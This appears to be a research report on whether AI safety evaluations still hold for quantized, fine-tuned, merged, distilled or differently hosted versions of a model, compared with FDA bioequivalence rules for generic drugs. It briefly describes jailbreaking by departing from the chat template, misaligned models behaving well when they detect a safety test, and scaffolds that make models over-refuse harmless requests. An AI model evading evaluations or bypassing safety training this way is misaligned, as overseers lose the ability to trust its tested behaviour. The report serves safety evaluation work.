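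Refusal is only one kind of safe behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with matched chat models. On prompts that tend to draw out abusive language, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and 41.9% for those fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. Stereotyping worsened most in the models trained by reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only whether a model complies with harmful requests could miss both problems.

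### Derivatives that seem safer

Fine-tuning sometimes improves safety scores. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested each version with 1,840 unsafe prompts (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 27.0% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 8.5% after fine-tuning on school maths. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 5.1% to 6.9% after fine-tuning on the same maths data, but fell to 3.6% when it was fine-tuned instead on science questions with worked reasoning.

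Some of the measured changes did not reflect a change in safety. Qwen3-4B's harmful rate appeared to rise to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice questions, but models trained this way had often learned to reply to everything with a single letter, and the AI judge labelled many of those letters unsafe. The choice of test could also reverse the result, as with the maths-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which looked safer than its parent on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

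Fine-tuning has varied effects on the safety of medical models, which are derivatives people might actually use. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with their base models. One family, UltraMedical, became safer, three became less safe, and in a fifth the effect depended on the model's size. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and Qwen3-32B's from 6.40 to 4.85, a larger drop for the larger model.

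As with quantization, a model's score on its intended task is a poor guide to whether its safe behaviour has survived. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that after a Llama-3.2-3B model was trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its score on medical exam questions held steady but its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

Counting refusals can also miss the change that matters. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. On a set of disinformation prompts, refusals fell from 67 to 12 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and rose from 9 to 60 in Mistral-small. A test that only counted refusals would have found a problem in the Llama model and an improvement in Mistral-small.

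### What the training changes inside the model

A model might refuse less because it can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probes to make this distinction in each parent model, then applied them unchanged to its derivatives.

At the end of the user's request, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well in all 138 derivatives as in the parents, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer begins, however, the two kinds of request were less separated than in the parents. The separation at that point was typically 38% of the parent's in derivatives with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

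The parent model's probe scores predicted only slightly better than guessing which requests a derivative would answer and which it would still refuse. This fits poorly with Ferrara's margin account of quantization, in which the parent's borderline decisions flip first.

The drift could serve as a low-compute screening test, since measuring it doesn't require the model to write any answers. It ranked derivatives of the same parent fairly well by how much refusal they had lost, and better than similar measurements ranked quantized builds. It can't replace a refusal test, because the same amount of drift corresponds to different losses of refusal in different models. Some Gemma derivatives drifted further than any version of Qwen3-32B but lost less of their refusal behaviour.

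### Merging

A merged model keeps only part of what each source model learned. Besides plain averaging, a common merging method is task arithmetic, which subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned version and adds the differences to the base. Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the base, 0.46 in a maths version and 0.37 in a Japanese version. The differences are +0.06 and −0.03, so the merged weight is 0.43.

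This arithmetic carries over unwanted changes along with wanted ones. If training on maths also weakened the model's refusals, the weight changes responsible are part of the same difference and enter the merged model too.

Merging models that all refuse reliably can preserve that behaviour. In a control test in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten pairwise merges of five such models still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites an earlier paper whose title, *Model merging and safety alignment: One bad model spoils the bunch*, suggests that a single unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that merged models may also behave unsafely in ways that none of their source models did, and may be easier to jailbreak, but it doesn't say how common these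 problems are.

Merging can also repair a model's safety, but a merge intended to do so can make it worse. *SafeTune* blended the weights of its medical model layer by layer, guided by how well each layer matched a pattern associated with safety. This brought refusals back up from 57.5% to 72.0% with almost no loss of medical skill. In a separate run, a crude full-strength patch made by task arithmetic cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

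### Why a distilled student can lack its teacher's refusals

To distil reasoning, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on a larger model's (the teacher's) solutions to problems in subjects such as maths and programming. There is no reason to refuse these problems, so the training data contains few refusals for the student to learn from. If the student started as a chat model with refusals of its own, the training can also weaken those, as other fine-tuning does, and the student may end up without either model's refusals.

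The best-known examples are the six models distilled from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists the Qwen or Llama model each one started from. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distillation from R1 reduced safety in every test it ran, and recommends further safety training after distillation. Kini and colleagues report that the share of failed attacks on a set of adversarial prompts fell from 80% for the original chat models to 20% for the distilled versions.

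Most of these tests compare a student with the model that supplied its weights, and fewer compare it with its teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used several teachers to train students in safe reasoning. It found that some larger, more capable teachers did worse with particular students, so the safety gap between teacher and student did not simply depend on size or ability.

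A student model may also copy the style of careful reasoning without reasoning as carefully. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether one model distilled from R1 refused often depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning, whereas gpt-oss-20b reached its decision gradually. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause, but the two models differ in many other ways.

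*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distillation made student models less safe even though it was meant to teach them to resist jailbreaks in many languages. It also cites parallel work in which students lost more safety when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word than when they learned only from its text.

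Refusals can still pass to the student model if the developer trains for them in the right way. One way is to train the student on its own answers, with the teacher correcting them, instead of having it imitate finished ones. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), this has reduced the loss of ability that often comes with safety training. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a version of this method with a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests. The students learned the safe behaviour without becoming too cautious.

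Distillation can also pass on a teacher model's faults more readily than its strengths. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that student models disproportionately picked up the teacher's wrong answers, and that this effect grew as training relied more heavily on the teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a trait that its training data never mentions, an effect known as subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

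If harmful traits spread in the same way, a developer could not make distillation safe just by filtering the teacher's answers. But the effect may be narrower than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect has appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in small Qwen and Gemma models, and attributes it to LoRA. If that is right, many derivatives would still be exposed, because LoRA is the most common kind of adapter training.

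Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, suggest that distillation could be used to test a model for misalignment. A misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognises a safety evaluation, but a weaker student that inherits the misalignment may hide it less well and so reveal the teacher's. In their experiments, the students' extra confessions largely disappeared when teacher and student did not start from the same base model. They also developed a way to distil abilities that greatly reduced the transfer of an animal preference, which they used as a stand-in for misalignment.

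On this evidence, hidden traits are most likely to pass between closely related models. DeepSeek's R1 students started from other companies' models, so they look less exposed to this risk, although they did lose refusals through ordinary fine-tuning.

### Does an evaluation transfer once the weights are public?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, say that safe behaviour does not survive distillation, fine-tuning and merging. They propose three tiers of access to AI, with tighter conditions for more capable models and no public weights for the most capable. They argue that once weights are public, the developer can't monitor, update or withdraw the derivatives others make, and nothing ensures that anyone tests them before use.

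The experiments Toh and Jain cite on this point all date from 2023, and most show researchers cheaply removing a model's safety training on purpose. These results establish that some derivatives would fail tests their parent passed. In their detailed argument, Toh and Jain claim little more than this, saying that a model "may" have such derivatives. In their conclusion, they go further and say that evaluation before release "does not survive open-weight release".

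Some derivatives stay about as safe as their parents. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance rose by less than 10 points in 54 of 138 derivatives, including 45 of the 48 trained on a single task. The GGUF builds at 5 bits or more that Kadadekar tested also stayed close to their parents. But nobody could have identified all the safe derivatives just from a description of how they were made. Training on school maths did not damage safety in seven of Cao's models but did in the eighth, and the outcome sometimes depended on the random seed. The evidence therefore supports checking ordinary derivatives before assuming that they have kept their parents' safe behaviour.

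Once a model is published, its refusal rate offers almost no protection against a determined person misusing it, because that person can choose or make a derivative that complies. How derivatives typically behave is irrelevant here, and a developer would need to know what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face. The ones it selected for closer study included coding assistants, models built to screen harmful content, and models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. An average result for such a varied collection would be of little use to a hospital choosing a medical model, because the hospital needs to know about one derivative. Testing that derivative and its parent on a few hundred harmful requests would reveal most of the large losses of refusal described here.

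## Does repackaging matter when the weights stay the same?

Repackaging can matter a lot. In one experiment, software that split each question into parts lowered six models' average score on a truthfulness test by 19 percentage points without changing their weights. A simpler arrangement changed that score by less than one point. Companies that host open models also run them in different ways, often without telling customers, so two services that offer the same model can behave differently.

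### What lies outside the weights

| Part of the package | What a new host or developer may do | Safety results most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) | Rewrite or drop it | How often the model refuses, flatters or stereotypes |
| Chat template | Use an old or wrong version | Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks |
| Input and output filters | Leave them out, or add others | How well the safeguards hold |
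| Sampling settings | Change the temperature or the length limit | How consistently the model refuses |
| Numerical kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic on a chip) | Use other hardware or faster routines | Decisions that were already close |
| Tools and agent software | Add search, code execution or several model calls | Findings that the model lacks a capability, and most measures of behaviour |

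Besides leaving out the developer's filters, a host may add its own. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists added safety layers among the things a host may change without renaming the model. Someone who tests an open model through such a host could conclude that the weights are safer than they are.

Chat templates matter because developers train a model to behave safely in one format. *ChatBug* (2024) found that users could bypass the safety training of eight leading models by departing from the template. A wrong template can also break ordinary functions. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a guide to running the Chinese model Kimi K2 on that serving program, recommends copies of the model with an updated template so that it can call tools properly.

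For sampling settings, the best evidence is Prasad and Pal's finding that a higher temperature destabilized individual safety decisions more than quantization did.

Numerical kernels can give different results because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Differences between real kernels are much smaller than this, and usually much smaller than the errors from 4-bit quantization. They probably matter only when two possible next words are almost tied, but one different word can change the rest of the answer.

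### How agent software changes safety scores

Agent software (also called a scaffold) may call a model several times, give it tools, or divide a task among several copies. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how three such arrangements affect safety scores. The experiment used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and four sets of test items:

- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions that test for social bias.
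- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test has 500 questions in which the user's views make one answer more flattering.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 500 requests. Some are harmful, and others only look harmful, so a model can fail by refusing too little or too much.

Each model answered the items directly and through all three arrangements. In the tool loop, known as ReAct, the model could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt before answering. In the critic arrangement, a second copy of the model looked for bias and errors in the first copy's answer, which the first copy could revise once. In map-reduce, the model broke the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

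Gringras set a margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. An arrangement counted as equivalent to direct use only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay between −2 and +2. Four of the twelve comparisons met that standard:

| Benchmark | Tool loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
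| BBQ | −0.21 (equivalent) | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 (equivalent) | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 (equivalent) | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 (equivalent) | +6.68 |

Positive numbers mean a safer score than with direct use. The sycophancy result for map-reduce just missed, because its interval reached +2.07.

Averages hid large differences between benchmarks and between models. Gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset much of the critic arrangement's loss on BBQ, so its score across all four benchmarks combined was only 0.8 points below direct use, which counts as equivalent. A company that deploys Opus 4.6 with map-reduce would learn almost nothing from the average sycophancy score, which barely changed even though Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

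Similar scores can also come from different faults. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the passage, while others are unanswerable, and the correct response is to say so. With a critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable questions and rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on the unanswerable ones. So the critic mostly made the models too cautious. Under map-reduce, by contrast, DeepSeek V3.2 chose a biased answer to 28.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 2.7%.

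#### Why map-reduce did so much damage

When the model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of logged runs, Gringras found signs of the options in at most 4% of the inputs to the calls that answered sub-questions. Putting the options back recovered 40 to 91% of the loss in four models, but none of it in Llama 4. Part of the loss may therefore come from how this software handles multiple-choice tests, and that part may not appear when people ask ordinary questions.

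Lost answer options can't explain every change, because the requests in XSTest and OR-Bench don't have any. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the harmful requests when used directly and 83.2% under map-reduce. The benchmark's overall score still rose because some models also refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2's rate of wrongly refusing them, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%.

The wording of the instructions inside the software also matters. Gringras ran three versions of a review process that made the same number of calls but gave different instructions. The mildest version changed no model's BBQ score by more than 4 points. The version that emphasized bias most lowered all six models' scores by 2.3 to 22.0 points, mostly because the models more often said that an answerable question could not be answered.

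A safety result can't be assumed to carry over even between two systems that both use "map-reduce". On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agent software, lost 4. The workers in the LangChain version saw the original question.

#### How far the good results reach

The tool loop's three equivalent results provide only limited reassurance. In about three-quarters of the logged runs, the model never used a tool, so the loop was effectively a single call with a longer prompt. The tools also had no internet access. Agents that browse websites or run code could behave quite differently, and even in this simple loop, the model scored 5 points lower on the refusal benchmark.

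Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without Opus, the overall loss under map-reduce falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on that model.

The experiment did not cover dangerous capabilities. The concern there is that tools could supply something the model lacks, such as a way to run and correct the code it writes. Gringras notes that leading developers already use agent software when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not when they produce the bias and truthfulness scores they publish.

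### The same model from different hosts

Many people use open models through a company that runs them on its own servers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether such companies were serving the models they advertised. They compared replies from 31 endpoints with replies from the weights that Meta had released. An endpoint is one model as offered by one host, and the 31 endpoints covered four Llama models and nine companies.

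A model gives varied replies to the same prompt, so a single mismatch proves nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore asked whether the host's replies resembled the reference replies as closely as the reference replies resembled each other. They took about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts and counted the positions at which two replies to the same prompt had the same character. The distance between host and reference is

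D = k(ref, ref) + k(host, host) − 2k(ref, host),

where k is the average number of matches between two replies from the sources in brackets. Suppose two reference replies match in 30 places on average, two host replies also match in 30, and mixed pairs match in only 22. Then D is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16. If the mixed pairs also matched in 30 places, D would be zero. A statistical test then shows whether D is larger than chance would produce.

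Eleven of the 31 endpoints, or 35%, differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Five of the nine companies hosted at least one of these endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed them all. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which did not see the research before its release.) Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect answers.

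These results date from the summer of 2024 and don't directly measure safety, since the prompts asked for ordinary text, code and chat. The test also can't identify why an endpoint fails. Quantization, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting could each be the cause.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did measure safety, but for unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The resellers' harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official service's to nearly twice as high. However, 11 of the 24 endpoints failed a check of the model's identity, so some of these differences probably come from different weights.

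In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) developed a test of whether a reseller is serving the advertised model. The test needs only 250 requests, but changed settings alone could make an endpoint fail it even when the model was the one advertised. That failure is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know which weights they are paying for, but it is useful to someone relying on a safety evaluation, because the evaluators tested the model with other settings.

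#### Checks by the developer

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, now offers tests that anyone can run on a host. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, many of which came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot fixed the temperature and a related setting on its own service, then compared that service with other hosts and found "widespread" differences.

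Its verifier first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then runs five benchmarks, covering text in images, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. The tool-call check grew out of an earlier verifier. That verifier sends a host the official prompts and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

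None of these six checks measures refusals. A host could pass them all and still refuse fewer harmful requests than Moonshot's service does, just as Kadadekar's quantized builds could lose refusals while keeping their quality.

### When the developer's own service goes wrong

A model can also change on its developer's servers. In August and September 2025, users of Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic, Claude's developer, confirmed that some had, and reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed fixes.

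Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the log on his blog, described an earlier round of faults as serving bugs. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were affected for 56.5 hours. Another bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September and had a greater effect in the last week. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

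The log concerns answer quality, so it is not evidence that refusals weakened. But for a month, some users who chose Sonnet 4 got something worse than the model evaluators had tested before release. Repeating a few of the release tests on the live service might have caught such a fault, though a small sample can easily miss a fault that affects only a small percentage of requests.

### What "the same model" has to specify

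For a safety result to apply without further argument, the evaluator's record and the deployed artifact need to match on:

- **The weights:** a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code.
- **Precision:** the number of bits used when the model runs, for the key-value cache as well as the weights. A host can download the right file and convert it to a lower precision afterwards.
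- **Template and tokenizer:** hashes of these too, since they are often in separate files that a hash of the weights doesn't cover.
- **System prompt and filters:** the exact text of the prompt and the version of each filter, or a statement that there were none.
- **Settings:** temperature, other sampling settings and the length limit.
- **Software:** the serving program and its version, the type of chip, and any tools or agent code, including the instructions inside that code.

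For a hosted model, the record also needs the host's name and the test date. Li and colleagues found that the speed of several hosted models changed within a few months, so they treat time as part of what defines a service.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the result is wrong. Gringras's tool loop changed the software and the prompt, yet three of its four scores stayed within the margin. The fourth did not, and a developer could not have known from a description of the loop which one to test again.

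People who run a model themselves can check everything on the list, but customers of a host mostly can't. If the host reveals the probability the model gives each word, an auditor with a reference copy can detect even quantization, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). But a host can withhold those probabilities, or serve the correct model only when it recognises an audit. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes audits with random queries that look like normal use. These audits target hosts that substitute a cheaper model or use fewer bits than advertised, so they might not reveal a missing filter.

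A stronger check is attestation, in which a protected part of the host's hardware signs a statement of which weights and software the host is running. This requires suitable hardware, a willing host and published hashes to compare with the statement. The statement would also have to cover the filters and the system prompt, which separate software often handles.

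## How do drug regulators decide that a copy is close enough to the original?

In the United States, a generic drug must contain the same active ingredient as the original and deliver nearly the same amount of it to the bloodstream at nearly the same rate. Companies often show this by giving both products to a few dozen healthy volunteers and comparing the drug levels in their blood. If the copy's average level, allowing for statistical error, is between 80% and 125% of the original's, the company can rely on the original's safety and efficacy trials.

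### Why a copy needs no patient trials of its own

A company has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and works, which usually takes large trials on patients. In 1984, Congress created a shorter approval process for copies through the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, or Hatch-Waxman Act. The maker of a generic names the approved drug it wants to copy and shows that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form (such as a tablet or capsule) and route into the body. It also has to show that the two products are bioequivalent. Inactive ingredients, such as fillers and coatings, can differ.

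Two drugs with the same active ingredient can have different effects. BEBAC, a consultancy for bioequivalence studies, describes several failures from the 1970s in its history of the field. One maker of digoxin, a heart drug, mixed its ingredients by rolling a closed drum across the floor, and the drug content of its tablets varied from 10% to 156%. Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, poisoned patients after a manufacturer changed the filler from calcium sulphate to lactose.

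After 1984, specialists debated how to compare a copied drug with the original. They soon agreed that laboratory tests of the contents were too permissive and that repeating the patient trials would take enormous studies, so they compromised on comparing blood levels in healthy volunteers. An equivalence test between an AI model and its derivative would be a similar compromise.

Regulators rely on blood levels because a copy that produces the same concentration of the same molecule in the blood over time should also produce the same concentration where the drug acts. It should therefore have the same benefits and side effects. Researchers can almost never measure the drug at that site, so the link between blood levels and levels at the site is an assumption. When FDA was drafting its rules in the 1970s, one commenter called this assumption "overly optimistic". FDA agreed that blood levels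 alone do not measure how much of a drug reaches its target, but considered the assumption scientifically valid.

The assumption doesn't hold for every drug. An antacid acts in the stomach and many creams act on the skin, so the level of drug in the blood is a poor measure of their effect. For some of these products, FDA may recommend a trial in patients that compares the copy, the original and a placebo, according to its 2022 draft of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*.

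Language models have no known counterpart to blood concentration. Neither quality scores nor measurements inside the network have proved reliable substitutes for testing refusals, so an equivalence test for models would probably have to measure safety-relevant behaviour directly.

FDA publishes its conclusions in a register, the Orange Book. A code beginning with A means FDA considers a product therapeutically equivalent to the original, so patients can expect the same effect and safety. A code beginning with B means the evidence does not yet support this. *Therapeutic equivalence* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA finalized its guidance on these codes in August 2026, with few changes from the 2022 draft.

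### What happens in a bioequivalence study

FDA's current recommendations are in FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), where ANDA stands for the abbreviated application that generic makers file. For an ordinary tablet, a study usually goes like this:

1. The company chooses a batch of its own product and a batch of the original, normally in the highest strength it plans to sell. The drug content of the two batches should differ by no more than 5%.
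2. It recruits healthy adults. At least 12 have to provide usable data, and most studies need more.
3. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, take the copy first, and the others take the original first. They fast for at least 8 hours beforehand, swallow the tablet with a glass of water and eat nothing for another 4 hours.
4. Staff take 12 to 18 blood samples from each volunteer, including one before the dose. They continue for at least three half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug).
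5. The volunteers wait for more than five half-lives, which leaves about 3% of the drug or less. They then take the other product, and the staff repeat the sampling.

Each volunteer takes both products, so lasting differences between people mostly cancel out. Using healthy people also reduces variation unrelated to the tablets. Under FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), an internationally agreed guideline, results from healthy volunteers are usually enough to predict how the products will compare in patients.

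Regulators want any difference between the products to be easy to see, even if that means testing them in unusual conditions. For example, if the original's label says that a chewable tablet can be taken with or without water, volunteers take it without, because that shows differences more clearly. Food can affect two complex formulations differently, so the FDA recommends testing such products both on an empty stomach and after a high-fat meal.

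FDA also adapts the test to the drug. It had 2,407 guidances for specific products by March 2026, and 61% of them recommended a design for a blood-level study or a similar one (Zhang, 2026, *Common Bioequivalence Study Design Deficiencies and How to Avoid Them*). FDA later issued a batch of 55, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Advances Generic Drug Competition With New Therapeutic Equivalence Guidance*. About half of the generic applications of the past 12 years included a blood-level or similar study. FDA can waive the study for some other products, such as simple oral solutions.

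#### Total exposure and peak

The staff plot each volunteer's drug concentration against time. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure to the drug, and the highest point (Cmax) is the peak concentration.

AUC is useful because of a simple equation:

AUC = f · D / CL,

where f is the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream, D is the dose, and CL is how quickly the person's body clears the drug. The dose is the same for both products. If the volunteer's body also clears the drug equally quickly both times, D and CL cancel out, and the ratio of the two AUCs is the ratio of the fractions absorbed. A ratio of 0.95 means that the copy delivers 95% as much of the drug as the original.

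Cmax is a cruder measure of how fast the body absorbs the drug. BEBAC points out that it may hardly change even when absorption speed changes substantially. In a simple model of a drug with a half-life of 7 hours, cutting the time needed to absorb half of the dose from 42 minutes to 21 raises Cmax by only about 10%. If an early effect matters to patients, as with a painkiller, FDA may therefore also ask for a comparison of the first part of the curve.

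### How the statistical test works

Statisticians first take logarithms of the AUC and Cmax values, which turns ratios into differences. For each measure, they then calculate the average ratio of copy to original and a 90% confidence interval around it. Both intervals must lie entirely between 80.00% and 125.00%.

This is a way of carrying out the two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a true ratio of 0.80 or less, and the other whether they rule out a true ratio of 1.25 or more. Each test has a 5% significance level, so the interval leaves out 5% at each end, which makes it a 90% interval rather than the more familiar 95%. A copy has to pass both tests. A true ratio can't be too low and too high at once, so a copy whose true ratio is outside the limits has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

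For a study in which n volunteers take each product once, with equal numbers starting on each, the interval on the logarithmic scale is

ln(R) ± t · s · √(2/n).

Here R is the observed ratio and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the measurements when the same person takes the same product repeatedly. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is 1.717 for 24 volunteers. A within-person variation of 20% gives an s of about 0.198, and 30% gives about 0.294.

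Suppose two companies each test a copy on 24 volunteers:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ratio | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Within-person variation | 20% | 30% |
| 90% confidence interval | 86 to 105% | 78 to 104% |
| Test against 0.80 (needs at least 1.717) | 3.01 | 1.39 |
| Test against 1.25 (needs at least 1.717) | 4.80 | 3.88 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

For Copy B, ln(0.90) is −0.105, and the interval extends 1.717 × 0.294 × 0.289 = 0.146 in each direction. It therefore runs from −0.251 to 0.040, which is 78% to 104% when converted back from logarithms.

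Copy B fails although its average of 90% is well inside the limits, because the study cannot rule out that it delivers less than 80%. It could still be close enough to the original, since if a study of 36 volunteers found the same ratio and variation, its interval would just fit within the limits. FDA's 2022 draft recommended that studies have at least an 80% chance of passing. To reach that, a company that knew in advance that its product had a true ratio of 0.90 and 30% variation would need about 80 volunteers. With Copy A's figures, it would need about 20. According to Zhang, having too few volunteers is one of the most common reasons why studies fail.

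The limits are therefore stricter than they look. With 24 volunteers and 20% variation, a copy passes only if its observed average is between about 88% and 113% of the original's. With 30% variation, the range narrows to between 93% and 108%.

#### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In 1972, the FDA began using a different rule. A copy passed if a study found no statistically significant difference from the original, provided the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. BEBAC notes that no other country adopted this approach.

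The rule could be too lenient or too strict. With 24 volunteers, a study that barely met the 80% condition could pass a copy with an observed difference of 14%, even though the 90% confidence interval would extend to about 26%. A very precise study could fail a copy over a real but harmless difference of 3%. In 1992, the FDA recommended the two one-sided tests instead.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI models. Kaya's finding of no significant change in Qwen3-4B after quantization did not establish that the two versions were equivalent. Gringras's test of agent software, by contrast, followed the drug regulators' approach.

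#### Preventing second chances

A company could still get a bad copy approved by repeating the study until it passed. If each study has a 5% chance of passing a copy that is exactly at the limit, 14 independent studies have about a 51% chance of producing at least one pass. The FDA therefore requires applicants to submit all their bioequivalence studies of the same formulation, including failures.

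Companies also have to settle the method before they analyse the results. Zhang describes an applicant whose study failed, and which then enrolled more volunteers until it passed. Another added variables to its statistical model after its study failed. The FDA accepted neither result. A company can add volunteers partway through if it states this plan in advance and uses a method that keeps the risk of a false pass at 5%.

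Companies cannot exclude a volunteer from the analysis for having an extreme result unless staff recorded at the time that the study's rules were broken, for example because the volunteer did not swallow a tablet. A narrow exception covers volunteers with almost no drug in their blood.

### How regulators choose the limits

The 80% and 125% limits are mostly a convention backed by medical judgement. In the early 1970s, a copy's average AUC had to be within 20% of the original's. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) explains the current limits as a "clinical judgment" that products outside them should not reach the market. FDA applies the same limits to a broad range of drugs, so this is a judgement about drugs in general.

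The upper limit is 125% rather than 120% because the test compares ratios. If a copy delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the copy. On the logarithmic scale, the limits are equally far from zero, at −0.223 and +0.223.

#### Tighter and wider limits

For some drugs, such as the blood thinner warfarin, a small change in dose can cause a life-threatening treatment failure or side effect. These are called narrow therapeutic index drugs. For other drugs, the standard limits are hard to meet because blood levels vary greatly even when the same person takes the same product twice. FDA considers a drug highly variable if this within-person variation is 30% or more and the drug does not have a narrow therapeutic index.

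In both cases, FDA can scale the limits to the variability of the original. A volunteer takes the original at least twice, so that researchers can measure how much its levels differ from one occasion to the next. The calculation was set out in FDA's 2021 draft of *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA*, and FDA has since moved the method to FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaced the 2001 guidance. With the constants in the 2021 draft, the limits work out roughly as follows:

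| Type of drug | Within-person standard deviation of the original (log scale) | Approximate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow therapeutic index | 0.05 | 95 to 105% |
| Narrow therapeutic index | 0.10 | 90 to 111% |
| Narrow therapeutic index | 0.25 | 80 to 125% |
| Highly variable | 0.294 | 77 to 130% |
| Highly variable | 0.40 | 70 to 143% |

A copy of a narrow therapeutic index drug must also meet the ordinary limits, so scaling can make the test stricter but never more lenient. The draft also limits how much more variable the copy can be than the original. This matters because a copy with the right average could still give a patient too much on one day and too little on the next. Each volunteer takes both products twice so that the variability of the two can be compared.

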